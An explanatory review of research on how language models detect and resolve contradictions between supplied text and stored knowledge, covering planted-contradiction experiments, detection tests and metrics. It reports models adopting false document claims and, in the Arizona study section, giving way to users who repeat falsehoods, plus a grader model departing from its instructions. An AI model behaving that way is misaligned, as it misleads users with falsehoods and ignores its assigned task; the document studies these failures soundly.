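# How large language models detect and resolve contradictions between new information and stored knowledge

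## What a knowledge conflict is and how it is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It learns facts, such as capital cities and drug doses, from the large body of writing it is trained on. The new text people later give it, such as search results or patient records, sometimes contradicts what it learned. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. The term also covers contradictions between two documents given to the model together, and contradictions within what the model learned.

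A model can resolve such a conflict wrongly by keeping an outdated fact when a document has the correct one, or by repeating a false claim from a document when it would have answered correctly without it. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) describes a search engine that advised users in May 2024 to add glue to pizza sauce. The system had retrieved a joke from a forum thread and repeated it, and nothing in the answer gave readers a reason to doubt it.

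### Where a model's knowledge sits

Much of the knowledge a model can use is in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, or the model's memory. The weights have no index of facts, so finding out what they contain requires questioning the model or examining its internal activity. The context is the text the model receives at the time of use: instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents. It affects the answer but doesn't change the weights. An explicit store is domain content that someone keeps outside the weights, in a database, a document collection, or the notes an AI agent saves between sessions. It affects an answer only after the system copies part of it into the context, so a model can contradict its own store because the system never fetched the relevant entry.

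A model's weights go out of date because training stops. The training text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, and developers keep using the same weights long after it because retraining is expensive. *Dated Data* (2024) distinguishes the cutoff that a developer reports from the effective cutoff, the date that the model's knowledge of a particular resource reflects. It finds large gaps between the two, which arise because web crawls include material from other dates and developers remove duplicates from training data imperfectly. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates cutoffs by testing models from the outside. It found two breaks in Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge, at February 2023 and December 2024, whereas Anthropic reported a cutoff of January 2025 and the model's own answer was April 2024. A model's answer about its own cutoff is therefore an unreliable basis for deciding whether a document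 is newer than its stored knowledge.

New information can reach a model through a user's message, a retrieved document, the result of a tool such as a web search, or further training. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents from an explicit store and places them in the context before the model answers. Further training changes the weights, either with a new body of text (continual training) or with a targeted change to a few facts (knowledge editing). *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), describes the drawbacks of each method. Continual training takes a lot of computing and can erase older knowledge, and editing can leave related facts inconsistent with the edited one. RAG, the standard remedy for stale knowledge, avoids both problems by leaving the weights unchanged, but every correction it delivers therefore contradicts what the weights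 store.

### Three types of conflict

Xu and colleagues sort conflicts by where the two contradictory pieces of information are held, and most later work uses their terms. For example, a hospital's stored guidance might give a blood pressure target of below 130/80 for adults with high blood pressure, while a new text gives below 160/100 (in millimetres of mercury, with the pressure during a heartbeat first and the pressure between beats second). *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to show how one wrong entry in an agent's memory can lead to wrong risk assessments and harmful prescriptions. The paper also tests memory systems on altered hypertension guidelines.

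A context-memory conflict occurs when the model learned 130/80 in training and has only the new text in its context. If the system has also retrieved the stored guidance, so that both figures are in the context, the conflict is inter-context. In an intra-memory conflict, which can occur without any document, the model answers 130/80 to one wording of the question and 140/90 to another. The same disagreement can change type depending on what the system retrieves, and a model that reads two conflicting documents usually also has knowledge from training that supports one of them.

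Knowing the type of conflict is not enough to determine which side is right. Xu and colleagues trace context-memory conflicts to either outdated weights, in which case the context is usually right, or misinformation in the context, in which case it is wrong. The two causes call for opposite responses, and Xu and colleagues criticise existing remedies for ignoring the difference. Inter-context conflicts are common in ordinary search. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) cites a finding that 25% of unambiguous factual questions put to Google return conflicting evidence. Intra-memory conflicts come from contradictory training text, from randomness in how models choose words, and from edits to a model that change its answer to one phrasing of a question but not to others. Xu and colleagues give an inconsistency rate of 13% for GPT-4 on commonsense questions.

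### Detection, localisation and resolution

A model can fail at several points when it reads the text with the 160/100 target. Detection is recognising that the two targets cannot both hold for the same patient. Localisation is identifying the exact statements that conflict, which may be one line in forty pages. Resolution is deciding what to answer or store. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested each ability separately in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*. For resolution, they asked the model to give both answers and leave the choice to the user. Zhao and colleagues focus on what enters a store, and their system updates the old entry, rejects the new one or flags both for a person to review.

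Models sometimes detect a conflict but still resolve it incorrectly. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, call it flagged adoption when a model mentions the conflict but follows a false document anyway. They call it silent adoption when the model follows the document without mentioning any conflict, which is a failure of detection.

The right way to resolve the conflict depends on why the texts differ, which a model cannot tell from the two figures alone. If the new text contains an error, the model should keep 130/80 and tell the user that the document gives a different figure.

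Alternatively, the guidance may have changed. According to the American College of Cardiology (ACC, 2025), the 2017 US guideline lowered the blood pressure target from below 140/90 to below 130/80 for most adults, and the 2025 edition kept it there. A model that still stored 140/90 should adopt the 2017 target. This explanation looks weak for 160/100 because US targets have been falling, though a text that is new to the system may be decades old. The system should therefore check the text's date and issuing body. If the text is newer and authoritative, the system should replace the stored target and mark the old one as superseded. If the text is older, the system should keep 130/80.

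The third possibility is a rule for different patients, such as those about to have surgery. A study of hip replacements, *Hypertension and grading are important risk factors for occult blood loss*, describes a hospital protocol, based on Chinese guidelines, that set a blood pressure target of below 160/100 for adults about to have surgery and below 150/90 for those aged 60 and over. *Secondary hypertension for the generalist* describes a 2026 update to British guidance that lets routine surgery go ahead without intervention at pressures up to 180/120. The contradiction disappears once the condition "before surgery" is stated. A model should store both targets, each with its patient group, and answer according to the patient.

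In guidelines and policies, most contradictions seem to disappear on a closer reading. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) compared recommendations on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drugs for diabetes, heart and kidney disease. It found 2,442 pairs that conflict only in particular circumstances, such as when a patient has two illnesses, and 37 that contradict each other outright. Policy documents often put a general rule in one clause and its exception in the next, so *CLASH* (2026), a system that searches them for contradictions, checks the five clauses on each side of a suspect clause before classifying it. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six types of conflict within a context, including misinformation, change over time, difference of perspective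 and ambiguity.

### Establishing what a model "knows"

To claim that a text contradicts a model's memory, an experimenter has to find out what the memory contains. The usual method is to ask the model the question without supporting text and treat this closed-book answer as a measure of its parametric knowledge. Wang and colleagues asked for 50 words about each subject and treated the response as what the model knew.

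One reply is weak evidence of what a model knows, since replies vary with the wording and with chance. More recent experiments therefore require more than one. Luo and colleagues kept a question only if every model in the study answered it correctly at least 80% of the time, which left 86 of 142 questions. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, ask each question once in free form and once as multiple choice, and keep the cases where the two answers agree. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) sorts facts into four grades, from highly known, where the model's most likely answer is always correct, to unknown, where no attempt is ever correct. Repeated runs are needed even when random sampling is switched off. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a case in which a model at that setting gave the same answer in nine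 of ten runs on one day, then reversed it in all three repeat runs less than a week later.

Even careful closed-book tests underestimate what a model has stored in its weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) gave 13 models the opening of a Wikipedia passage, cut off just before a fact, and counted the fact as encoded if the model could complete it. It then asked for the same fact in ordinary questions, in different wordings and in both directions (where a band first played, and which band first played there). Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet failed to recall 26–34% of them without intermediate reasoning. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three smaller models and trained a classifier on the models' internal activity to score the answers. For 9% of the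 questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it in the 1,000 attempts. It is debatable whether knowledge that a model never expresses should count as one side of a conflict, but these results make a failed closed-book test weaker evidence than it seems that the model lacks the fact.

Strict filters select the facts that a model recalls most easily, so results for those facts may not carry over to the rest. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) required correct answers to two wordings of each question, and in eight small models only 1.5% to 20.9% of 1,500 questions passed. What a model appears to know also depends on the conversation. In 46 cases where Llama 3.2 3B had accepted a user's false correction, the study asked the original question again. With the same weights, the model answered 16 correctly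 when the full conversation was in the context, and 42 when the false correction and the argument around it were removed, leaving only the question and a neutral acknowledgement.

### Triples, graphs and trees

Some explicit stores hold plain prose, and others hold facts in a form a program can compare, such as triples. A triple is a fact written as subject, relation and object, for example (France, capital, Paris) or (adults with high blood pressure, treatment target, below 130/80). A knowledge graph is a set of triples in which the entities are nodes and the relations are links between them. To check a new triple, a program can look up stored triples with the same subject and relation. If the relation allows only one value, a different object signals a possible conflict.

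A knowledge tree arranges the content of a domain in a hierarchy, where lower items inherit from higher ones or depend on them. For example, "adults awaiting surgery" might sit below "adults with high blood pressure" and inherit its blood pressure target unless it has one of its own. A target of 160/100 would be an exception if it were entered for adults awaiting surgery, but would contradict the existing target if it were entered for all adults with high blood pressure.

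A bare triple cannot record a date, a source or a condition. If a program drops "before surgery" when it extracts the new target, it creates a contradiction that the original texts did not contain. Calderon and colleagues used whole statements instead of triples because the facts in their documents could involve several relations at once.

### The main measures

The oldest measure is how often a model's answers follow the context, its memory, or neither. It describes a tendency but doesn't show whether that tendency is good. A model that follows the context 90% of the time is doing well if its documents are nearly always right, but badly if someone has tampered with them. Context reliability, written π, is how often the context is right in a given use.

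The detection rate is the share of real conflicts that the model flags. It depends on which text is checked for flags. Luo and colleagues score both the answer and the reasoning trace, the working text that many models write before they answer and that chat products often hide. A model that flags everything has a perfect detection rate, so the rate means little without the false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that the model flags as conflicts. Sun and colleagues therefore pair their planted conflicts with controls that have the same question and number of passages but no contradiction. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) subtracts the false alarm rate on matched correct items from the detection rate, so a model that flags everything scores zero.

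*Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that checks passages for conflicts as they enter a store. On 617 pairs of passages from PDF documents, the system found 78.7% of the conflicts and wrongly flagged 9 of the 396 harmless pairs (2.3%). About 95% of its alarms were correct, partly because more than a third of the pairs conflicted. If only one pair in a hundred did, the same two rates would yield roughly 225 false alarms for every 79 conflicts it found, and most alarms would be wrong. The false alarm rate also depends on which harmless pairs are tested. On a fact-checking dataset, the same system flagged 11.3% of pairs in which one text supported the other and 30.7% of pairs in which the evidence was inconclusive.

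Pham Van and Tran measure resolution with a correct-minus-wrong score. A correct answer scores one point, a wrong answer minus one, and an abstention zero, and the average is multiplied by 100. A model that answers 100 questions and gets 60 right scores 20. A model that gets 45 right, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 45 scores 35, although plain accuracy would rank it lower. Answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more likely right than wrong. The score weights right and wrong answers equally, but in a clinic a wrong answer might deserve a heavier penalty.

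### What each kind of evidence can show

Much of the apparent disagreement about how models handle conflicts comes from differences in study design. In experiments with planted contradictions, researchers write the false text and keep the question fixed, so they know what caused any change in the answer. These experiments cannot measure how often conflicts arise in real use, or whether the new information or the stored knowledge is usually right. Detection tests measure whether a model can recognise a contradiction when told to look for one, which is easier than mentioning one unprompted. Measurements inside a model can reveal traces of a conflict that do not appear in the answer. Those traces may not influence the answer, so researchers have to alter them and check whether the answer changes.

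Studies of real documents and working systems are more realistic than studies that plant conflicts, but they usually have weaker controls and sometimes lack an agreed right answer. Trials of remedies, including checks against a knowledge graph or tree, show whether a remedy helps on a particular mix of true and false contexts, but a different mix can reverse how the remedies rank. Decision theory can derive the best response for a given context reliability, but its conclusions are only as sound as its assumptions, which need to be tested by experiment.

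## Experiments with planted contradictions: memory or new text

Much of the evidence on context-memory conflict comes from experiments in which researchers write the contradiction themselves. They record a model's closed-book answer to a question, write a passage that supports a different answer, and ask again with the passage in the context. Over many questions, they count how often the model gives its stored answer and how often it gives the planted one.

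The early experiments seemed to give conflicting results. In some, models mostly ignored text that contradicted their memory, while in others a single false passage changed most answers.

### Building the contradiction

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, on planted contradictions. For each question, they asked the model for an answer and supporting background information. They then replaced the answer with another of the same type and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting the new answer, which they call counter-memory. One question asked for the capital of the Kingdom of France, and the stored answer was Paris. The counter-memory named Néma, a town in Mauritania, citing two invented pieces of evidence, a listing on the French government's website and a royal palace in the town.

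The researchers used two checks to remove weak items. First, a separate program tested whether each passage supported its answer. Second, the researchers showed each model the background it had written and asked the question again. A model that changed its answer even after seeing its own background probably had no firm answer to contradict. On PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions built from triples, between 2.3% and 16.6% of answers changed, depending on the model.

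In the final test, the model chose between its stored answer, the planted answer and "uncertain". The usual score is the memorisation ratio, m / (m + c), where m is the number of stored answers and c is the number of planted ones. A model that gives 30 stored answers, 60 planted answers and 10 "uncertain" replies has a ratio of 33%. The ratio ignores "uncertain" replies, so a model that gives 90 of them in 100 questions and splits the other ten evenly between stored and planted answers scores 50%, the same as a model that splits all 100 evenly.

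### Swapped names, coherent passages and mixed evidence

Longpre and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, used entity substitution. They replaced every mention of the stored answer in a supporting passage with another name of the same type. The models tended to keep their stored answers. Xie and colleagues repeated the procedure with newer models and got the same result, most clearly with ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2. A likely reason is that the rest of the altered text still points to the original answer. In Xie and colleagues' example, a sentence about Washington D.C. is changed to say that London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument.

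When the counter-memory was a passage that ChatGPT had written from scratch, most of the same models switched to the planted answer. The researchers read 50 of the cases in which a model kept its stored answer, and most involved either common sense that is hard to override or a passage that didn't directly contradict the answer. The models and questions were the same in both tests, so the passage must account for the reversal. Xie and colleagues plausibly attribute it to coherence, but the generated passages also contain invented supporting details that passages with only a name swapped lack, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

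Adding a passage that supported the stored answer made the models favour memory again. The table gives memorisation ratios on PopQA for different mixtures of passages.

| Passages for the stored answer | Passages against it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 34.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
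| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 83.7% |

Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the label is open to question. If two equally reliable passages contradict each other, the model should rely on what it already knew, so careful weighing would also produce a ratio above 50% with one passage on each side. The effect of order is harder to defend, because a passage's position in a randomly ordered context is not evidence of whether it is true. Llama2-7B kept its stored answer in 33.3% of cases when the supporting passage came first and in 82.8% when it came second, whereas GPT-4 barely changed (60.9% and 62.7%).

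*ClashEval* (2024), by Wu, Wu and Zou, tested six models on more than 1,200 questions in six subject areas, including drug doses and Olympic records, using documents with planted errors that ranged from slight to absurd. The models replaced a correct stored answer with a document's wrong one more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the error was large or when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer.

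*CONFLICTBANK* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison between single passages and mixed evidence on a larger scale, with 553,117 questions drawn from the public knowledge graph Wikidata. All 12 models had memorisation ratios below 50% when the only passage contradicted their stored knowledge, and above 50% when a supporting passage was added. The pattern Xie and colleagues found therefore doesn't depend on their particular questions or models.

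ConflictBank also compares three causes of contradiction. Some passages give a false answer, some make a claim about a future date, such as that Elon Musk is chief executive of Google in 2035, and some describe a different person with the same name. Models followed the dated and same-name passages more readily than the false ones, and Su and colleagues conclude that subtle conflicts confuse models more than outright errors do. But a claim about 2035 doesn't contradict a fact about today, and two people called Elon Musk can have attended different universities. Whether the model made a mistake depends on whether the question made clear which year or person it meant.

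Su and colleagues also put contradictions into models' weights by training them further on text, one third of which conflicted with the rest. Mistral-7B then gave its original answers 37.6% less often. The rate returned to its earlier level when the context contained the correct passage, so the training had damaged the model's recall but not its ability to use documents.

### Changing the task

In all these experiments, models answered questions with the help of passages. Sun, Bai and Dredze (*Task Matters*, 2025) kept the contradictions fixed and varied the task. They tested five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (Mistral-7B, two sizes of OLMo2 and two of Qwen2.5) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

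Their questions came from two existing collections in which each question has at least two defensible answers. They asked each model, in several wordings, whether each answer was correct, and kept a question only if the model always accepted one answer and rejected the other. This left 177 questions for OLMo2-7B and 7,250 for GPT-5.2. Because each model had its own test set, differences between models may partly reflect different questions.

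Each question had one passage that agreed with the model's answer and several that contradicted it. For example, if a model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder thrown out by an asteroid impact, a plausible contradiction would attribute them to the gravity of Mars and an implausible one to a dance party. The plausible contradictions were real passages from the collections. GPT-4o rewrote passages to make the implausible ones, and it also wrote a version of each plausible contradiction that explained why its answer was right.

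In the first task, the model had to copy the sentence that answers the question, which needs almost no knowledge. In the second, it had to answer only from the passage, and in the third, it had to ignore the passage and answer from memory. In the last two, it had to report both answers, either from one passage and its own knowledge or from two passages that disagreed. The table gives scores out of 100 for Qwen2.5-14B on the first three tasks. On the memory task, an answer is correct if it matches the model's own stored answer.

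| Task | Agreeing passage | Plausible contradiction | Plausible, with explanation | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a sentence | 78.4 | 79.5 | 82.8 | 81.2 |
| Answer from the passage only | 87.4 | 70.2 | 85.5 | 41.6 |
| Answer from memory only | 76.7 | 25.7 | 4.1 | 48.4 |

Contradictions did not affect copying. On the other two tasks, which required answering from memory alone or from the passage alone, the model still used the source it had been told to ignore. GPT-5.2 had the same problem. Its score on the memory task was 89.2 with an agreeing passage, 33.7 with a plausible contradiction, and 71.8 with an implausible one. On the passage task, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible contradictions than with agreeing passages.

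Explanations have a drawback for anyone who wants a model to use its documents more. Adding one raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on the passage task by 15 points but reduced its score on the memory task to nearly zero. When Sun, Bai and Dredze instead repeated the plausible passage until it was about as long as the explained version, the passage score also rose, and the memory score fell less.

To check whether these models were just bad at following instructions, the researchers gave two of them weaker and stronger versions of the same instructions. On the memory task, Mistral-7B scored 15 to 23 with a plausible contradiction and 47 to 55 with an agreeing passage across all three strengths, which supports the main result. On the passage task, however, it scored higher with plausible contradictions (54 to 58) than with agreeing passages (44 to 46), whereas in the main experiment it scored lower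 with them (28.5 against 65.3). The paper reports that the relative pattern held, but for this model that seems true only of the memory task.

When the context contained both an agreeing and a contradictory passage, every model was better at reporting both answers if the contradiction was implausible. GPT-5.2 scored 66.6 with implausible contradictions and 59.7 with plausible ones. One would expect the opposite if models trusted believable text and dismissed the rest. Perhaps two answers are easier to keep apart when one is implausible.

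Sun, Bai and Dredze argue that earlier findings looked inconsistent because they came from different tasks. This can only be part of the explanation, since Xie and colleagues got opposite results from the same models on the same task by changing how they wrote the passage. An experiment that uses only one task, or only one way of writing the passage, therefore can't support a general claim that models prefer memory or context.

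Stored knowledge can also distort the grading of such experiments. Researchers often have a second model decide whether a free-text reply matches the reference answer. In 50 examples that Sun, Bai and Dredze checked by hand, GPT-4o's grades matched human grades less closely than the human grades matched each other (0.79 against 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). One question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The tested model answered yes and repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked the reply wrong because the advice was dangerous, although it had been instructed only to compare answers. The researchers switched to multiple-choice questions to avoid the problem.

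### What predicts which source wins

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, looked for the factors that decide whether a model answers from memory or from the new text. They repeated a 2023 experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick. Each prompt has one false sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital of Poland. They tested 31 models from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3), with up to 32 billion parameters. The main test had 47,299 prompts about 218 countries, and five smaller ones covered athletes' sports, books' authors, companies' founders, companies' headquarters and official languages.

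Larger models gave the stored answer more often. The rank correlation between size and the rate of stored answers was 0.53 across all the tests, where 1 would mean that every larger model had a higher rate than every smaller one. This is partly because larger models know more. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test even without a contradiction, so they had no stored answer to give. The correlation for authors was 0.81. For capitals and official languages, which most of the models knew well, it was 0.48 and 0.43. These lower figures are a better guide to how size affects which source a model uses when it has both.

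Some models gave the stored capital more often for countries that appear more often in ordinary text. Pythia-12B gave it for 10.9% of prompts about the least-mentioned countries and 74.5% of prompts about the most-mentioned. The trend met the researchers' threshold in 17 of the 31 models, but Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no trend. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that the Qwen3 models trained on so much text that they may have firmly stored facts about even rarely mentioned countries, or that the word counts, which come from a general collection of web pages, news and Wikipedia, may not match Qwen3's training data.

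Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model, lowered the rate of stored answers by an average of 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and by 5.0 in Ministral-3's reasoning models. It raised the rate by 20.9 points in Ministral-3's instruction-following models. Developers therefore can't assume that post-training makes a model more likely to answer from the documents it is given.

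The wording of the question had the largest effect. With the standard format, Qwen3-14B never gave the stored capital. When the prompt kept the same false statement but ended with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the model gave the stored capital 95.0% of the time. The same change took Qwen3-32B from 2.1% to 95.2%. A percentage for "reliance on context" therefore means little without the exact prompt.

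Text placed between the false sentence and the question also affected how often models gave the planted answer, even when the text was irrelevant. A paragraph of 128 tokens (word fragments) about plant cells raised Pythia-2.8B's rate of planted answers from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same paragraph often lowered the rate, by 38.8 points in one Ministral-3 model. A coherent passage that elaborated on the false claim raised the rate in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points.

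That last result helps clarify a disagreement about the effect of model size. Xie and colleagues found that larger models kept their stored answers more often when names had been swapped, and Fouilhé and colleagues found the same for one-sentence claims. In ConflictBank's test with two passages, larger models of the same family gave up their stored answers more often. In the Qwen3 base models, a coherent passage nearly removed the difference between sizes, raising the rate of planted answers from 40% to 96% in the largest model and from 89% to 95% in the smallest. So larger models appear more resistant to bare assertions but not much more resistant to developed arguments. ConflictBank's opposite result remains unexplained.

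A model can give the planted answer without processing the claim's meaning. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed the sentence to say that the capital is *not* the planted city, Pythia-160M still preferred that city in 97% of prompts, as it had before. It seems to have been copying a name that appeared nearby. The same change reduced Pythia-12B's preference for the planted city from 51% to 9%.

These results come from small open models, because the method needs access to the probabilities a model assigns. The researchers also used raw text without the formatting that chat products add, and allowed only ten tokens for the answer, which was too few for the reasoning models to reason first. The exact percentages probably don't carry over to current commercial assistants, but the sensitivity to phrasing might, because it was much greater in the newer model families than in GPT-2, where changes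 in phrasing shifted the results by 7 to 16 points.

### Repetition as evidence and as pressure

Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested what happens when a user keeps repeating a false claim to a model. As Hedrih (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, they wrote 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and presented each one to a model 50 times in a single conversation. The seven models, all now several generations old, were DeepSeek-R1, Meta's Llama-3-70B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini).

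GPT-3.5 affirmed 3 of the 100 statements at the first prompt and 18 at the fiftieth. Each model gave 5,000 replies in total. GPT-3.5 affirmed the statement in 12.3% of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3.1%, and each of the other five models in less than 1.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 0.08%, or four replies. These rates slightly overstate agreement, because the annotators also counted a reply as affirming if it rejected the statement but introduced another serious falsehood. Obscure statements made up 18% of the set and 23.4% of the affirmations.

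A second experiment used 33 increasingly forceful prompts that ended in insults. According to ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 affirmed falsehoods in 22.2% of its replies. Many of these affirmations were sarcastic, and annotators agreed less about DeepSeek-R1 than about any other model, so the figure is a weak measure of how persuadable DeepSeek-R1 was.

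Whether repetition should change a model's answer depends on whether the repeats are independent. Suppose a stored answer is nine times as likely to be right as its rival, and a source is three times as likely to state the rival when the rival is true as when the stored answer is true. One source stating the rival cuts the odds in favour of the stored answer from 9:1 to 3:1. A second independent source cuts them to 1:1, and a third makes the rival more likely to be right. If the second and third sources copied the first, the odds stay at 3:1.

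The Arizona conversations are an extreme case of copying. One user makes the same statement 50 times without support, so the last 49 statements add almost no information about whether it is true. The rise from 3 to 18 affirmations is hard to explain as a response to evidence. Some models also swung back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same claim, whereas an answer based on accumulating evidence should settle. The growing conversation may contribute too, since each reply that agrees with the user becomes context for the next. Separating this effect from repetition would require a comparison with equally long conversations about something else.

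In the third Arizona experiment, seven models were shown their own false replies in new conversations. ScholarPeer reports that four of them corrected every false reply. The models could give the right answer once the earlier conversation was gone, as they could when Dutta and colleagues removed false corrections from the context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its errors, but it had made only four.

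Repeating a claim also sways models when there is no user or argument behind it. In the Pythia models, Fouilhé and colleagues found that stating the false capital twice instead of once raised the preference for it to between 85% and 97% at every size. The larger models had preferred the planted city in only about half of the prompts or fewer after one statement, so the second had a large effect on them even though it added no information. Sun, Bai and Dredze found that after they repeated a passage, the remaining errors leaned towards whichever answer appeared more often. Models seem to respond to the number of times a claim appears. None of these experiments compares three independent documents with three copies of one, so they can't show whether models give any weight to independence.

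In Stuff (2026), researchers describe having models generate true and false statements about films and books, then check those statements in a separate session. Afterwards, the researchers mentioned a false detail in passing, with phrases such as "For me, I really love the scene where …". They gave no evidence that the scene existed and simply wrote as if it did. Models sometimes accepted details that they had already identified as false.

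A model that never gave way to users would fail in a different way, by rejecting their valid corrections. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) therefore include both conversations that push a model towards a falsehood and conversations that try to correct a mistake. The Arizona study includes only the first kind, so a model that rejected everything a user said would get a perfect score in its first two experiments.

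### Whether the chosen answer was right

The same problem affects the memorisation ratio. Xie and colleagues kept questions that a model had answered wrongly, reasoning that a wrong answer is also stored in the weights. Without supporting text, ChatGPT was wrong on 44.4% of PopQA questions and GPT-4 on 48.7%. In one example, the model's stored answer was that Martin Ransohoff produced the film *The Cardinal*, and the counter-memory named Otto Preminger, who did produce it. Switching to Preminger corrects an error, while switching from Paris to Néma introduces one. Both lower the memorisation ratio by the same amount, so the ratio can't show whether a passage made the answer better or worse.

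Planted passages are also unusual. A model typically writes them to support one answer, and they have no author, date or reputation to check. Sun, Bai and Dredze cite work in which models given real documents updated their answers more reliably than synthetic tests suggest.

Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) show in *MILLSTONE* that human writing can have a strong effect too. They asked nine models neutrally worded questions about 107 contested issues in the United States, and gave them published arguments with varying balance between the two sides. Without any arguments, models took the same side at least 95% of the time in 38.6% of model-issue pairs. Arguments still shifted the models' positions on many issues, so their openness to new text isn't limited to machine-written passages. On a few issues the arguments backfired. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, moved 12.2% towards supporting a TikTok ban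 after reading only arguments against one.

Unlike questions of fact, most of these issues have no agreed right answer, so *MILLSTONE* can measure how far a model's opinion moves but not whether it should have moved. Triedman and Shmatikov decline to call a high score good or bad, but they point out that whoever controls an authoritative source could use a model's openness to shape what it tells its users.

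## Tests of whether models notice a contradiction

When a model reads that the capital of France is Néma and still answers Paris, it may have noticed the contradiction and rejected the passage, or it may have ignored the passage. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, so detection tests measure whether the model noticed the contradiction.

Tests may ask the model to compare a text with its own knowledge, a user's claim with a database, or two documents with each other. Some tell the model to look for a conflict and others don't. Many include no cases without a conflict, so they can't measure false alarms.

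### Comparing a text with what the model knows

Wang and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on GPT-3.5 in 2023. They started with the model's own 50-word descriptions of 9,083 topics in 20 fields. They altered each description by entity substitution, replacing a name, date, place or number. If a description contained none of these, they swapped the topic itself for another from the same field.

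In the first task, the model received either the original or the altered description and had to classify whether the description conflicted with its stored knowledge. The second task added a question about one detail. The correct answer was "yes" only if the description was altered and the question was about the altered detail. In the third task, the model had to give two answers to a question, one from the text and one from its stored knowledge.

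The table gives GPT-3.5's results with different prompts. "Alarms right" is the share of reported conflicts that were real.

| Prompt | Task 1: detected | Task 1: alarms right | Task 2: detected | Task 2: alarms right | Task 3: both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 14.4% | 99.9% | 15.1% | 61.5% | 3.1% |
| With worked examples | 35.1% | 99.9% | 86.0% | 39.5% | 28.5% |
| Reason step by step | 63.9% | 99.8% | 37.5% | 84.3% | 47.3% |
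| Wang and colleagues' own prompts | 72.8% | 89.3% | 42.6% | 71.8% | 56.9% |

GPT-3.5 missed most of the conflicts when asked directly. Its detection rate on the first task more than quadrupled when it reasoned step by step, so it must have had much of the knowledge it needed but failed to use it.

When the model reported a conflict on the first task, it was nearly always right, but false alarms were unlikely because the original texts were the model's own words. A real document that agrees with the model uses different wording and includes details the model never mentioned, so false alarms are probably more common in practice. Wang and colleagues' own prompt, which made the model check the text sentence by sentence, found the most conflicts but also raised more false alarms. Its false alarm rate was about 9%, assuming the test had equal numbers of original and altered texts.

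The paper's main score, F1, combines the detection rate with the share of flagged texts that do conflict. F1 can be misleadingly high for a model that flags too many texts. On a test in which half the texts conflict, flagging every text gives an F1 of 0.67. GPT-3.5 scored lower than that, with 0.25 on the plain question and 0.52 with worked examples.

The wording of the question also affected performance. In prompts with worked examples, the question was changed from whether the text conflicted with the model's knowledge to whether it was "consistent with" that knowledge. This raised F1 from 0.53 to 0.73 on the first task but lowered it from 0.54 to 0.14 on the second.

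Further training helped more than any prompt. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on examples from political science and tested it on geology. In the first task, it detected 93.0% of the conflicts, and 97.7% of the conflicts it reported were real. In the second task, its F1 was only 0.75. Faulty test items may explain part of the gap, since human annotators found a perfectly clear conflict in 96% of the items they checked for the first task but in only 83.5% for the second.

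GPT-3.5 did best on the first two tasks in history and health sciences, while art history and anthropology were among the harder fields. Wang and colleagues suggest that models are better at spotting conflicts in fields where their training text contains many of them, but did not test this. How they altered the texts could also matter, because swapping the whole topic made a conflict easier to spot than changing one detail. This can't explain the result for history, where they changed only a detail in 449 of 451 texts, but it may help explain the result for art history, where they did so in 426 of 485.

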